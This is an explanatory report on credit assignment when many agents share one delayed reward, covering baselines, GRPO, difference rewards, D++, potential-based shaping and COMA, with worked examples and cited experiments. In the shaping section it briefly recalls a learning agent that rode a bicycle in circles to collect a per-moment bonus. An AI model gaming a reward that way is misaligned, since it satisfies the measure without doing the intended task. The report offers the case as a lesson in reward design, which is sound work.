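# Assigning Credit When Many Simultaneous Agent Actions Share One Delayed Outcome

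## How one late outcome hides the effect of each action

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring the results of its actions and making it more likely to repeat actions that came before a high score. Credit assignment means working out how much each action contributed to an outcome, so that training can make that action more or less likely. This is trivial when a single action gets an immediate score, hard when many actions precede a single score, and harder still when several agents act at once and the score arrives long afterwards. For example, a city's traffic lights might be scored only on how many cars got through that day, and a team of language models that writes a program together might get only one pass or fail at the end.

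Minsky (1961) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asking how a machine that wins at chess or checkers could "assign credit for the success among the multitude of decisions" behind it. He argued that giving each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit works only where the decisions are nearly independent, and that machines built that way can solve very little. His cautionary example was Friedberg's program, which tried to learn programming by generating random programs of 64 instructions, running them, and reinforcing every instruction separately after each success. It learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought it was slow because the credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions that function together.

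Friedberg's instructions and the chess game illustrate two halves of the problem. Structural credit concerns which part of the system mattered, whether an instruction, an agent, or one of an agent's parallel actions. Temporal credit concerns which moment mattered, as when the twelfth move decides a game that ends on the sixtieth. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses "structural" only for the parameters of a neural network and treats credit among agents as a separate topic, but this report uses the word for agents and parallel actions.

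*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) treats the structural half of credit assignment in teams as a design question. Given a single "world utility" that rates the whole system, what reward should each learner pursue so that the whole system does well? The simplest answer is to give every agent the same reward, the team outcome G.

### From an outcome to an update

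A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A policy gradient method adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely in proportion to the reward that followed them. After one episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task, the update for agent i is

G × ∇ log π_i(a_i | s)

Here s is the situation, a_i is the action that agent i took, and π_i(a_i | s) is the probability its policy gave that action. The second factor, the score, is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make a_i more likely. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) explain in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* that this product averages to the true gradient of the expected reward, so many small steps along it improve the policy. When the agents share a reward, G is the same for all of them, and only the score differs from agent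 to agent.

Raw outcomes work poorly as multipliers. If every episode scores between 90 and 100, every action, good or bad, gets a large upward push, and learning depends on the small differences between these pushes. The usual remedy is to subtract a reference value, called the baseline. The result is the advantage, which is positive when the episode went better than the baseline and negative when it went worse. A natural baseline is the expected outcome in that situation. A learned model called a critic predicts it, sometimes from the situation alone and sometimes from the actions as well.

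Critics are expensive when the policy is a large language model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the critic is typically as large as the model in training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without one. The trainer samples a group of K answers to the same prompt, scores each, and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer then gets that answer's advantage. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, while the other six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each token in a right answer gets about +1.73 and each token in a wrong one gets about −0.58. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how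 it compares with the other answers to the same prompt.

The mean in the formula includes the answer's own reward, which technically breaks the independence that a baseline needs. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) shows that this only shrinks the advantage by a factor of (K − 1)/K, compared with using the mean reward of the other K − 1 answers. Changing the learning rate makes up for the difference.

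Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the goal of training when rewards are right-or-wrong and groups are large. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the goal shifts from the success rate p to 2 arcsin √p, which puts extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, the share of the training signal going to such prompts rose from 13.9% to 24.7%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the same effect in a group that splits seven to one, where the small standard deviation inflates the advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division. No version learns from a group in which all the answers earn the same reward, and Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% with eight answers per prompt. Some trainers discard these groups, but *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*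 (2026) finds that the advantages in the remaining groups are then biased, with or without the division.

### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward does not change what agent i learns, as long as b is independent of that agent's own action given the situation.

The baseline contributes b × ∇ log π_i(a_i | s) to the update. Fix the situation s. Since b and a_i are independent given s, the average of this product is the average of b times the average score. And the average score is

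Σ_a π_i(a | s) ∇ log π_i(a | s) = Σ_a ∇π_i(a | s) = ∇ Σ_a π_i(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

The first equality holds because ∇ log π equals ∇π/π. The last two hold because the probabilities of all the actions add up to 1 for any parameters. So the baseline's average contribution is zero in every situation, and therefore zero overall.

The argument holds even if b varies or predicts poorly. Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, state that in a team, b may depend on the situation and on the actions of all the other agents, because agents who choose simultaneously draw their actions independently given the situation. But b may not depend on anything that a_i could have influenced. Venkatraman and colleagues exclude later tokens, the realized reward, and any feedback that followed from the action. In a team, the same rule excludes a teammate's reply to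 agent i's message.

A poor baseline therefore adds noise but not bias. Lowe and colleagues object that baselines are troublesome in teams because the other agents keep changing, which makes predictions outdated. But even an outdated prediction is independent of the action being evaluated, so it does not introduce bias.

An experiment by Venkatraman and colleagues shows how much noise alone can hurt training. They trained a small language model to solve Sudoku puzzles, one cell per turn, with a single reward at the end of each attempt. They compared a critic given the same information as the model with one also given the solved grid, which the proof allows because the solution does not depend on the model's moves. The better-informed critic led to higher rewards than the ordinary critic or a group mean, and the same ranking held in their three other comparisons, though each setting had only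 two or three runs. The advantages always used the actual final reward, so the extra information could help only by making the updates less noisy.

### Counting good actions

A small example makes the noise from teammates exact. N agents each choose between a good action (a_i = 1) and a bad one (a_i = 0), each with probability 1/2 and independently of the rest. The outcome G is the number of good actions. Each policy has one parameter, the log-odds of acting well, for which the score works out as a_i − 1/2. With the mean of G, N/2, as the baseline, agent i's update is

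(a_i − 1/2)(G − N/2)

A positive update makes the good action more likely. To separate agent i from its teammates, write x_j = a_j − 1/2 for each agent, so that every x_j is +1/2 or −1/2. Then G − N/2 is the sum of all the x_j, and the update becomes

x_i² + x_i × (sum of x_j over the other N − 1 agents)

The first term is always 1/4. The second averages zero because the teammates' actions are independent of agent i's. The mean update is therefore 1/4, which equals the true gradient, so shared reward moves every agent in the right direction on average. The second term has variance 1/4 × (N − 1)/4 and standard deviation √(N − 1)/4, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/√(N − 1).

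Suppose four of ten agents act well in an episode. The outcome is one below the mean, so each of those four gets an update of ½ × (−1) = −½ and becomes less likely to act well next time, because the other six acted badly. Those six get +½, which correctly makes them more likely to act well, but this is partly luck. If seven agents had acted well, the three who acted badly would have become more likely to do so again.

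| Agents | Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong push | No push | Right push | Episodes until the mean is twice its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 25% | 25% | 50% | 36 |
| 101 | 0.10 | 46% | 0% | 54% | 400 |
| 1,001 | 0.03 | 49% | 0% | 51% | 4,000 |

Each push is what one agent gets from a single episode. An episode gives no push when exactly half of the agents act well, which can happen only if N is even. With 101 agents, a single episode is barely better than a coin toss for judging whether any one agent acted well. Averaging over M episodes divides the noise by √M, so the number of episodes needed for a given precision grows in proportion to N − 1.

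Without the baseline, the mean update would still be 1/4, but with 101 agents the standard deviation would be about 25 instead of 2.5. Because the baseline is a constant, it cannot remove the variation in teammates' actions from one episode to the next.

### How general the growth is

The counting example is deliberately simple, and one might suspect that the N − 1 comes from its simplicity. Kuba and colleagues proved a bound for the general case. They compared an update computed from the value of everyone's joint action with one computed from agent i's action alone, averaged over what the others might do. The extra variance of the first is at most

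(N − 1)(εB)² / (1 − γ²)

where B is the largest size of agent i's score, ε is the largest effect that any single agent's choice can have on the expected outcome, measured against that agent's average choice, and γ is the discount on later rewards. In the counting example B and ε are both 1/2 and there is only one step, so γ can be set to zero. The bound comes to (N − 1)/16, exactly the variance computed above. As an upper bound it allows for tasks where the noise grows more slowly, for instance because most agents hardly affect the result.

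Measurements in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Yang and Liu, 2026) fit the pattern. Yang and Liu used a congestion game in which N agents each send one unit of demand to one of N resources and all share the cost of overloading. The game is simple enough to compute the true gradient, so they could measure the noise around it. The noise's variance rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500, a little faster than in proportion to the number of agents.

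They also trained agents to schedule jobs on cloud servers, using a method that adds guidance from a mathematical model of the servers. With two agents, standard methods did about as well as theirs. With ten, the better of the two standard methods scored about −28.7, compared with −9.7 for theirs, even though the standard method trained for two and a half times as long. The guidance also carries knowledge about the task, so the gap cannot be attributed to noise alone.

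The problem can be far worse when actions must fit together. Lowe and colleagues considered N agents that each choose at random between two actions and receive a reward only when all their actions match. They found that a single episode's chance of giving a step in the right direction falls as (1/2)^N. This result requires the agents to match on one particular action, because rewarding agreement on either action would make the true gradient zero at the starting point. With ten agents, about one episode in a thousand gives such a step, and the rest provide no learning signal.

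Could a cleverer algorithm get more out of the shared reward? Minsky quotes a doubt of Newell's on this point, that "win, lose or draw" may simply contain too little information to learn from. In 2005 Bagnell and Ng, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, made the doubt precise with a near-twin of the counting example. Each of n agents has one right action, unknown in advance, and the reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly. There are 2^n possible sets of right answers. One trial returns one of only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)^m different records, and with too few records no learner can tell the possibilities apart. Any algorithm that sees only the total therefore needs at least

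(0.32n − log 4) / log(n + 1)

trials in the worst case, which is roughly linear in n. For a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial a day, Bagnell and Ng speak of the order of 100,000 days. Their explicit formula gives about 2,800, which is still more than seven years. If each agent can see its own reward, and affects only a limited number of neighbours, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of n. The way out is more information than the total contains.

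### What delay adds

The same arithmetic applies when agents act repeatedly over time. Suppose each of the N agents takes T actions before the outcome arrives, and G counts the good ones among all NT. The other NT − 1 actions now add noise to the signal from any one action, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 1/√(NT − 1).

Realistic values of T are large. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, reports that agent tasks typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-engineering setup that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Ten agents with 64 turns each would take 640 actions per outcome. If those actions contributed independently, as in the counting example, each one's signal would be about a twenty-fifth of its noise, and the last column of the table would show about 2,600 episodes. GRPO does not separate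 the actions' effects. In Zhang's example, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

Delay is in one way easier to handle than a large number of agents. Agent i's current action cannot have influenced what happened earlier, so the proof allows a baseline to use the whole history up to that moment. A critic that re-estimates the expected outcome at every turn can therefore subtract the effects of luck and skill in earlier turns, leaving only the later turns as noise.

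### Noise averages out and bias does not

A signal is unbiased if its average update points in the direction that improves the team outcome. Shared reward with a proper baseline is unbiased for any team size, and its only problem is noise. Other rules are less noisy, but some of them achieve this by introducing bias. Bagnell and Ng show this tradeoff in a simulated ring of computers, where a machine is more likely to fail if its neighbour has failed and the agents must decide which machines to reboot. Agents learning from their own local rewards improved much faster than agents learning from the global reward. But they had no guarantee of reaching the best result for the network, because a purely local reward doesn't penalize an agent when its own failure spreads to other machines.

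A reward with no noise can still push an agent in the wrong direction. In the counting example, this happens if action 1 earns agent i one point but takes two from the rest of the team. If agent i is rewarded only for its own point, with a baseline of 1/2, its update is exactly +1/4 in every episode, although the true gradient is now −1/4. More episodes will not reveal the error, whereas under shared reward they would eventually bring the average update to −1/4. Comparing the outcome with what it would have been had agent i chosen action 0, which is the idea behind difference rewards, gives an unbiased signal with the right sign in both versions of the example and no noise from teammates.

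## Rewarding each agent for the difference it made

A difference reward compares the outcome the team got with the outcome it would have got had one agent acted differently. For agent i it is

D_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i)

Here a_−i stands for the actions of all the other agents, and c_i is a default action, such as doing nothing. *Multirobot Coordination for Space Exploration* (Yliniemi, Agogino and Tumer, 2014) gives the example of a team of rovers photographing rocks on Mars, where pictures of hundreds of different rocks are worth more than hundreds of pictures of the same one. A difference reward credits a rover only for what the team's collection would have lacked without that rover.

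### Why raising the difference raises the outcome

The subtracted term contains the default and the teammates' actions, but not a_i. If agent i switches from action a to action a′ while its teammates act as before, that term stays the same, and

D_i(a′) − D_i(a) = G(a′, a_−i) − G(a, a_−i)

The subtracted term in D_i does not depend on agent i's action, so any change of action by agent i that raises D_i raises G by the same amount. This also makes the term a valid baseline in a policy gradient update, where it changes the noise but not the average update.

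In the counting example, where G is the number of good actions, the default can be the bad action (0). Replacing agent i's action with 0 lowers the count by a_i, so D_i = a_i. The update (a_i − ½) × D_i is ½ after a good action and 0 after a bad one. Its mean is still ¼, but its standard deviation is now also ¼ for any number of agents. With 101 agents, four episodes give the precision that took 400 under shared reward. When four of ten agents act well, those four get +½ instead of −½. Bagnell and Ng's lower bound does not apply here because recomputing G for each agent provides information that the single total lacks.

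The remaining noise comes from agent i's own random choice, and its size depends on the default. With the good action as the default, the update is 0 after a good action and ½ after a bad one, which is just as noisy. With a default of ½, halfway between the two actions, the update is exactly ¼ in every episode. An agent can't actually choose ½, but G can still be computed with that value.

### Factored and learnable rewards

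Difference rewards come from David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer's work at NASA's Ames Research Center around 2000. In *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, they argue that an agent's reward should have two properties. It should be factored, meaning that if only that agent changes its behaviour, its reward rises or stays level exactly when the team outcome does. It should also have high learnability, which is the reward's sensitivity to the agent's own behaviour divided by its sensitivity to the other agents' behaviour.

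They also show that a reward is factored exactly when it can be written as a function of G and of things the agent cannot affect, and that function increases with G. Shared reward, which they call a "team game", trivially meets this condition, as does G minus any quantity the agent cannot affect.

In the counting example, agent i's own action has an effect of 1 on G, while the combined effect of the other actions, measured as the length of the gradient, is √(N − 1). The learnability of the shared reward is therefore 1/√(N − 1), the same as its signal-to-noise ratio. The difference reward D_i = a_i does not depend on the teammates' actions, so its learnability is infinite. Tumer and Agogino (2002), in *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, point out that a factored reward cannot in general have infinite learnability. It does here because no agent's contribution depends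 on what the others do.

Wolpert and Tumer called the difference reward with a fixed default the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him. Their "aristocrat utility" instead subtracts the average outcome over everything the agent might have done:

AU_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − Σ_a π_i(a) G(a, a_−i)

Under some approximations, this is the most learnable of all difference rewards. But the average depends on the agent's current action probabilities, which change once the agent starts learning from a new reward, so it is soon out of date. To avoid this, Wolpert and Tumer replaced the average outcome with the outcome of the average action, a fictitious action that takes each option fractionally. The two outcomes are equal when G responds linearly to the agent's action, and close when G is smooth.

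The changing average isn't a problem in policy gradient training, because the baseline proof holds whatever the current probabilities are. COMA, a later method, subtracts the same kind of average and estimates it with a learned critic.

### Sixty agents and a crowded bar

Wolpert and Tumer compared three defaults with shared reward on a version of the El Farol bar problem, the economist Brian Arthur's puzzle about a bar that people enjoy only when it is neither empty nor packed. Each week, 60 agents each chose one of seven attendance plans, all covering the same number of nights, from one to six depending on the version. A night with x visitors added x × e^(−x/c) to the outcome, an amount that is highest when x = c. Each agent simply kept an average of its past rewards for each plan, weighted toward recent weeks, and chose plans with higher averages more often. Wolpert and Tumer averaged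 the results over 20 runs and used the range of exploration settings that worked best for each reward.

In the one-night version, c was 3. The best arrangement puts three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh, for an outcome of about 6.6. An even spread scores about 3.4. Wolpert and Tumer report in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* that agents that learned from differences against the average action soon reached the optimum, and those whose default was staying home did quite well. Shared reward did poorly in all six versions. When Wolpert and Tumer varied the team's size, shared reward was adequate for small teams but fell behind as they grew.

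The choice of default action mattered a good deal. The average action worked well in every version. Staying home worked slightly less well as a default when plans covered more nights. Attending all seven nights did badly as a default when plans covered few nights, but matched the average action when they covered six.

A rough calculation accounts for most of this. One agent in 60 changes a night's score only a little, so the effect of its plan is approximately the sum of its effects on the separate nights. Let v be the week-to-week variance in the effect of one extra visitor on one night, and treat the nights as independent. The difference reward then adds up one such effect for every night on which the plan and the default differ, in proportion to the gap between them. Its variance for a given plan is

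| Nights in the plan | Default: stay home | Default: attend every night | Default: average action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0v | 6.0v | 0.86v |
| 3 | 3.0v | 4.0v | 1.71v |
| 6 | 6.0v | 1.0v | 0.86v |

A default close to what the agent usually does leaves the least noise. The calculation overstates the weakness of staying home as a default, since performance with it declined only slightly in the experiment. Staying home also requires less attendance data. In the one-night version, an agent can compute its reward from the attendance on the night it went, whereas using the average action as the default requires the figures for all seven nights.

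Tumer and Agogino found the same ranking in a task that lasted many steps. Their agents collected tokens of different values on a grid, with 40 agents moving for 20 steps or 100 agents moving for 32. When the valuable tokens lay in one corner, agents rewarded for their own tokens all crowded into it and did worse than agents moving at random. Agents given the shared reward did a little better but learned slowly, especially in the larger team. Results were nearly optimal when each agent's reward was the team's result minus what it would have been had the agent taken the average action. With 100 agents, this clearly beat subtracting what the result would have been without the agent.

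### Computing the difference

The trainer first chooses the default, which must not depend on the action the agent actually took. Removing the agent is simplest if G makes sense for a smaller team. A null action, such as a rover standing still, keeps the team the same size. Using the average action usually gives a less noisy reward, but the program that computes G has to accept fractional actions. Otherwise, the trainer can average G over the actions available to the agent, which takes one extra evaluation per action.

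After each episode, the trainer computes G once for what happened and once more for each agent with that agent's action replaced by a single default, for a total of N + 1 evaluations. It then uses D_i in place of G in agent i's update. "Difference Rewards Policy Gradients" (Castellini et al., 2020) describes Dr.Reinforce, an algorithm that combines difference rewards with policy gradients in this way for tasks whose reward function the trainer knows.

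The extra evaluations can be cheap, because much of G often cancels. Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a beach divided into sections, where a section with x visitors scores x × e^(−x/7). Removing an agent changes only its own section, so its difference reward is

D_i = x × e^(−x/7) − (x − 1) × e^(−(x−1)/7)

The seventh visitor to a section raises the outcome by about 0.03, and the twentieth lowers it by about 0.11. Yliniemi and colleagues note that when an exact calculation is impractical, a simple approximation often helps considerably, as long as it removes most of the noise from the other agents.

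### When several agents must act together

Suppose a table needs at least three agents to lift it, and the team scores 1 if it lifts the table and 0 otherwise. If one or two agents lift, each gets a difference reward of 0, because the table stays on the floor with or without that agent. If three lift, each gets 1, because the other two would have failed. If four lift, each gets 0 again, because the other three would still have lifted the table. The Shapley value is meant to share out credit in such cases.

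These zeros are very common, though they are not biased. If each of ten agents lifts with probability 0.1, an agent that lifts finds exactly two others lifting 17% of the time. If the table needs six agents instead, a lifting agent finds exactly five others lifting about once in 1,200 attempts. The difference reward removes noise from the shared reward, but it cannot supply a signal when an agent's action hardly ever changes the outcome.

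Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, proposed adding imagined partners. Instead of removing agent i, the trainer adds n copies of it and divides the improvement by n:

D++_i(n) = [G(with n extra copies of agent i) − G] / n

When an agent lifts the three-person table alone, adding one copy of it leaves G at 0 and adding two raises G to 1, so the reward is 1/2. With one real partner lifting, a single copy is enough and the reward is 1. If the table needs six agents, a lone lifter gets 1/5. The reward therefore grows as the team gets closer to having enough agents. Setting n to −1 removes the agent and gives the ordinary difference reward.

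D++ alone fails in the opposite case, once three agents are lifting. Extra copies then add nothing, so the reward drops to zero, while the ordinary difference is 1. The full procedure therefore uses both, as Zerbel and Tumer describe in *The Power of Suggestion*. The trainer computes the ordinary difference and the D++ reward with the largest number of copies allowed. If the D++ reward is no larger, the agent gets the ordinary difference. Otherwise, the trainer adds copies one at a time and stops as soon as the reward increases.

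Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested this with simulated robots that had to observe points of interest together. Twelve identical robots explored ten points, each of which needed three observers in one version and six in another. In two other versions, nine robots of different types explored 15 points. D++ did better than both shared reward and ordinary difference rewards. Researchers still use this kind of task as a hard test. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes how coordination gets harder as the number of robots required increases.

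The alignment proof does not cover D++, because agent i's action determines what its copies do and so affects both terms. Suppose each lifter uses fuel worth 0.1. An agent that lifts alone changes the outcome from 0 to −0.1, so its true difference is −0.1. With two copies the outcome would be 0.7, so D++ gives the agent (0.7 + 0.1)/2 = +0.4. This encouragement is useful if partners eventually arrive, but the error persists if they never do. Zerbel and Tumer address a related problem by letting a supervisor choose the imagined partners. For a target that needs six observers, the supervisor can suggest partners that do nothing, so the agent isn't encouraged to wait there.

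Copies are also the wrong partners when a task needs agents of different types. In *Dirichlet-Multinomial Counterfactual Rewards for Heterogeneous Multiagent Systems*, Dixit, Zerbel and Tumer tested standard D++ on 18 rovers of three types with ten points of interest, and the rovers failed to learn to coordinate. Rahmattalabi and colleagues had reported good results with their mixed teams of nine, so the evidence conflicts. Dixit and colleagues' method learns from experience which types of partner tend to produce a reward, and it scored over 40% better than choosing partner types at random.

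### Adding prior knowledge safely

A designer who knows something about the task can also reward promising steps directly, but these extra rewards can teach the wrong behavior. Devlin and colleagues recall an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle to a destination. It received a small bonus for every moment it stayed upright, and it learned to ride in circles.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), the potential, which is higher for situations that look more promising. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is again the discount. Over an episode, the potential gained on entering a situation is cancelled on leaving it. If the final potential is zero, the discounted extras add up to −Φ(starting situation) whatever the agent did in between, so it can't increase this total by riding in circles.

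Devlin and colleagues combined this with difference rewards in two ways:

- DRiP adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward. It preserves the set of joint policies that agents could have learned from difference rewards alone.
- CaP keeps the shared reward and uses the outcome without agent i as the potential, so it needs no hand-written knowledge. It preserves the Nash equilibria of the original task, the combinations of behaviour in which no agent can gain by changing alone.

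They first tested both methods on the beach problem, with 100 agents, five sections and 30 runs. When each agent made a single move, DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than difference rewards alone. But its potential gave each agent a preferred section, and following those preferences would produce the best possible arrangement, with seven agents on each of four sections and 72 on the fifth. The speed-up therefore reflects how much of the answer the designers supplied. A misleading potential, which favoured slightly overcrowded sections, lowered DRiP's final score, though it still matched the score of shared reward combined with its best potential. CaP beat plain shared reward in both the one-move and five-move versions.

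A grid task is better evidence, because the potential there encoded only the advice that agents should move away from the centre. Four agents looked for four points of interest near the corners of a 100 × 100 grid, and 5% of their moves failed. DRiP performed 196% better than difference rewards alone. Even a purely local reward beat plain difference rewards, probably because agents seldom got in each other's way and the harder problem was finding anything to observe.

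### What the teammates would have done instead

Devlin and colleagues also conclude that there must be tasks in which difference rewards change the Nash equilibria. This can happen over several steps, because agent i's earlier actions may have influenced what its teammates did later, and therefore the term that the trainer subtracts. It doesn't contradict the alignment proof, which applies to a single simultaneous decision, where D_i preserves every comparison between agent i's actions.

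Suppose agent 1 opens a door, and agent 2 sees it open, walks through and earns the team 10 points. If the door had stayed shut, the team would have scored 0, so agent 1's difference should be 10. A trainer who deletes agent 1's action from the record but leaves agent 2's walk in place computes a difference of 10 − 10 = 0. Agent 1 then gets no credit for opening the door, and training on more episodes will not correct the error.

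Keeping the teammates' recorded actions is correct when they would have acted the same way whatever the agent did. In an example from Tumer and Agogino, two agents move for two steps along a row of squares containing tokens worth 10 and 5. Agent 2 takes the 10 on its first step, but agent 1 is heading for the same square and would have reached it on the second. Agent 2's differences are +10 on the first step and −10 on the second, which total zero. If agent 2 goes the other way and picks up the 5, the team's total rises from 10 to 15 and agent 2's difference is 5. An agent rewarded only for the tokens it collected would keep taking the 10.

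When teammates react to an agent's action, the trainer can replay the episode from the changed action and let them respond again. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) applies this to two language models, a Thinker that writes notes and a Solver that reads them before answering. To score the Thinker, the trainer runs the Solver again without the notes and subtracts the second result from the first. The second result doesn't depend on what the Thinker wrote, so the signal is unbiased.

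A replay is also random, however. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and the Solver answers a question correctly 60% of the time with the notes and 50% without them. Under the raw shared reward, the number that multiplies the Thinker's score has an average square of 0.6. Subtracting one replay lowers this to 0.5, and subtracting the average of many replays lowers it to 0.25. Most of the reduction comes from averaging, and each additional replay requires another run of the model.

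Wolpert and Tumer's original definition avoids replay by resetting to a fixed default everything that agent i affected, including its teammates' later actions. In the door example, this removes both the opening and the walk, so the outcome is 0 and the difference is 10, which is correct. The trainer only has to know what the agent affected, not how events would otherwise have gone. But the more an agent affects, the less of its teammates' noise the subtraction removes. If it affects everything, the agent's reward is just the shared reward minus a constant. In their experiments, Wolpert and Tumer assumed that agents did not significantly affect each other's actions.

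Every version of the method requires the value of G for events that did not happen. A simulator or an explicit formula provides this value, but a trainer working with real traffic or real customers may have neither. The survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites air traffic flow as an application where one agent's effect can be isolated, but warns that this may not be possible in general. In *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues identify an unknown formula for G and missing information about the other agents as common obstacles. They have each agent use a local estimate of the team's outcome instead.

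## Estimating the counterfactual with a learned model

Many tasks offer no way to recompute G with one action changed. The video game StarCraft, for example, has no easy way to return to a chosen moment and replay it with a different command. The alternative is to train a model on observed outcomes and use it to predict what would have happened under other actions. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar et al., 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, COMA.

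### How COMA works

COMA trains one critic, Q(s, a), to predict the reward still to come from the situation s and the actions a of all the agents. The advantage of agent i's action is

A_i = Q(s, a) − Σ_b π_i(b | h_i) Q(s, (b, a_−i))

The sum runs over every action b that agent i could have taken, h_i is what the agent has observed and done so far, and the teammates' actions a_−i stay fixed. This is Wolpert and Tumer's aristocrat utility with the critic's prediction in place of G. It requires no default action, and the baseline proof applies to the sum because the sum does not depend on the action the agent took.

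The critic is needed only during training, and afterwards each agent acts on its own observations. The critic can therefore use information that no agent has, such as the position of every unit on the map. But *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) warns that a critic based only on the true state is incorrect when agents see just part of that state. The agents' actions depend on what they remember, so the critic also needs their histories.

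COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions and the agent's identity as inputs and has one output for each of that agent's own actions, so a single pass through the network gives every value in the sum. A critic with one output per joint action would be far too large, since five agents with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Computing the values in the sum with a simulator takes many evaluations. *Look Back* (2026) counts 1 + 20K evaluations per episode for COMA in a one-step test with K agents, so 60 agents need 1,201, compared with 61 for ordinary difference rewards.

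Training repeats the following steps:

1. The agents play a few episodes with their current policies, plus some extra randomness so that they keep trying every action. Foerster and colleagues reduced this randomness over the first 750 episodes.
2. For each time step, the trainer computes a target for the critic. The target mixes the rewards that followed with predictions from an older copy of the critic. Learning from one's own predictions in this way is known as bootstrapping.
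3. The trainer works backwards from the end of the episodes, moving the critic's predictions towards the targets.
4. The trainer computes A_i for every agent at every time step, adds up the products A_i × ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i), and updates the policies once. The next round starts with new episodes.

### Two robots and a crate

Suppose two robots have to move a crate. Robot 1 can lift, push or wait, and robot 2 lifts or waits with probability 1/2 each. The critic's values and the resulting advantages for robot 1 are

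| Robot 1's action | Probability | Q if robot 2 lifts | Advantage | Q if robot 2 waits | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 0.5 | 10 | +2.4 | 2 | −1.1 |
| Push | 0.3 | 6 | −1.6 | 5 | +1.9 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 4 | −3.6 | 3 | −0.1 |

If robot 2 lifts, the baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.6. If robot 2 waits, it is 3.1.

A critic that predicts from the situation alone would use the average of these, 5.35, in both cases. Suppose robot 2 waits and robot 1 pushes, which is robot 1's best response. With that baseline, robot 1 becomes less likely to push because the value of 5 is below 5.35, even though robot 2 caused the shortfall. COMA compares 5 with 3.1 and makes pushing more likely. Averaged over robot 2's two actions, both baselines give pushing an advantage of 0.15, so they differ only in how much noise they leave in the estimate.

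### The StarCraft experiments

Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles between two sides with the same units. A separate agent controlled each unit on one side, and the game's built-in AI controlled the other side. An agent could see only as far as its unit could shoot. All agents shared the same reward, but much of it was not delayed, because at every time step they received the damage they had dealt minus half the damage they had taken, plus bonuses for kills and for winning.

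The comparison methods removed parts of COMA one at a time. Independent critics each used only their own agent's observations. A central V critic predicted expected return from the global state, without using any agent's actions. The "Q − V" version used a central critic that evaluated actions, but subtracted V instead of the counterfactual baseline. The table gives average win rates in percent over 35 training runs. For the independent critics, it shows the better of two versions. Under the scripted rule, units ran into range and attacked one enemy at a time.

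| Battle | Scripted rule | Independent critics | Central V | Central Q − V | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 67 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 36 | 39 | 47 |

COMA had the highest average of the learning methods in every battle. The comparison with Q − V isolates the effect of the counterfactual baseline, which added between 4 and 10 points. Centralizing the critic helped more than the baseline did in three of the four battles. In the mixed battle, the scripted rule beat the average COMA run by 16 points.

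### When the critic is wrong

In the crate example, suppose robot 2 lifts and the critic overestimates the value of robot 1 waiting by 5, at 9 instead of 4. The baseline rises from 7.6 to 8.6, and the advantage of waiting goes from −3.6 to +0.4. Lifting still has the larger advantage, at +1.4, but whenever robot 1 waits while robot 2 lifts, the update makes waiting more likely instead of less.

Error in the baseline adds only noise. The bias comes from the first term, Q(s, a), which the critic also estimates. A trainer can avoid this bias by replacing Q(s, a) with the reward that actually followed and using the critic only for the subtracted sum. This adds noise from everything that happens later in the episode.

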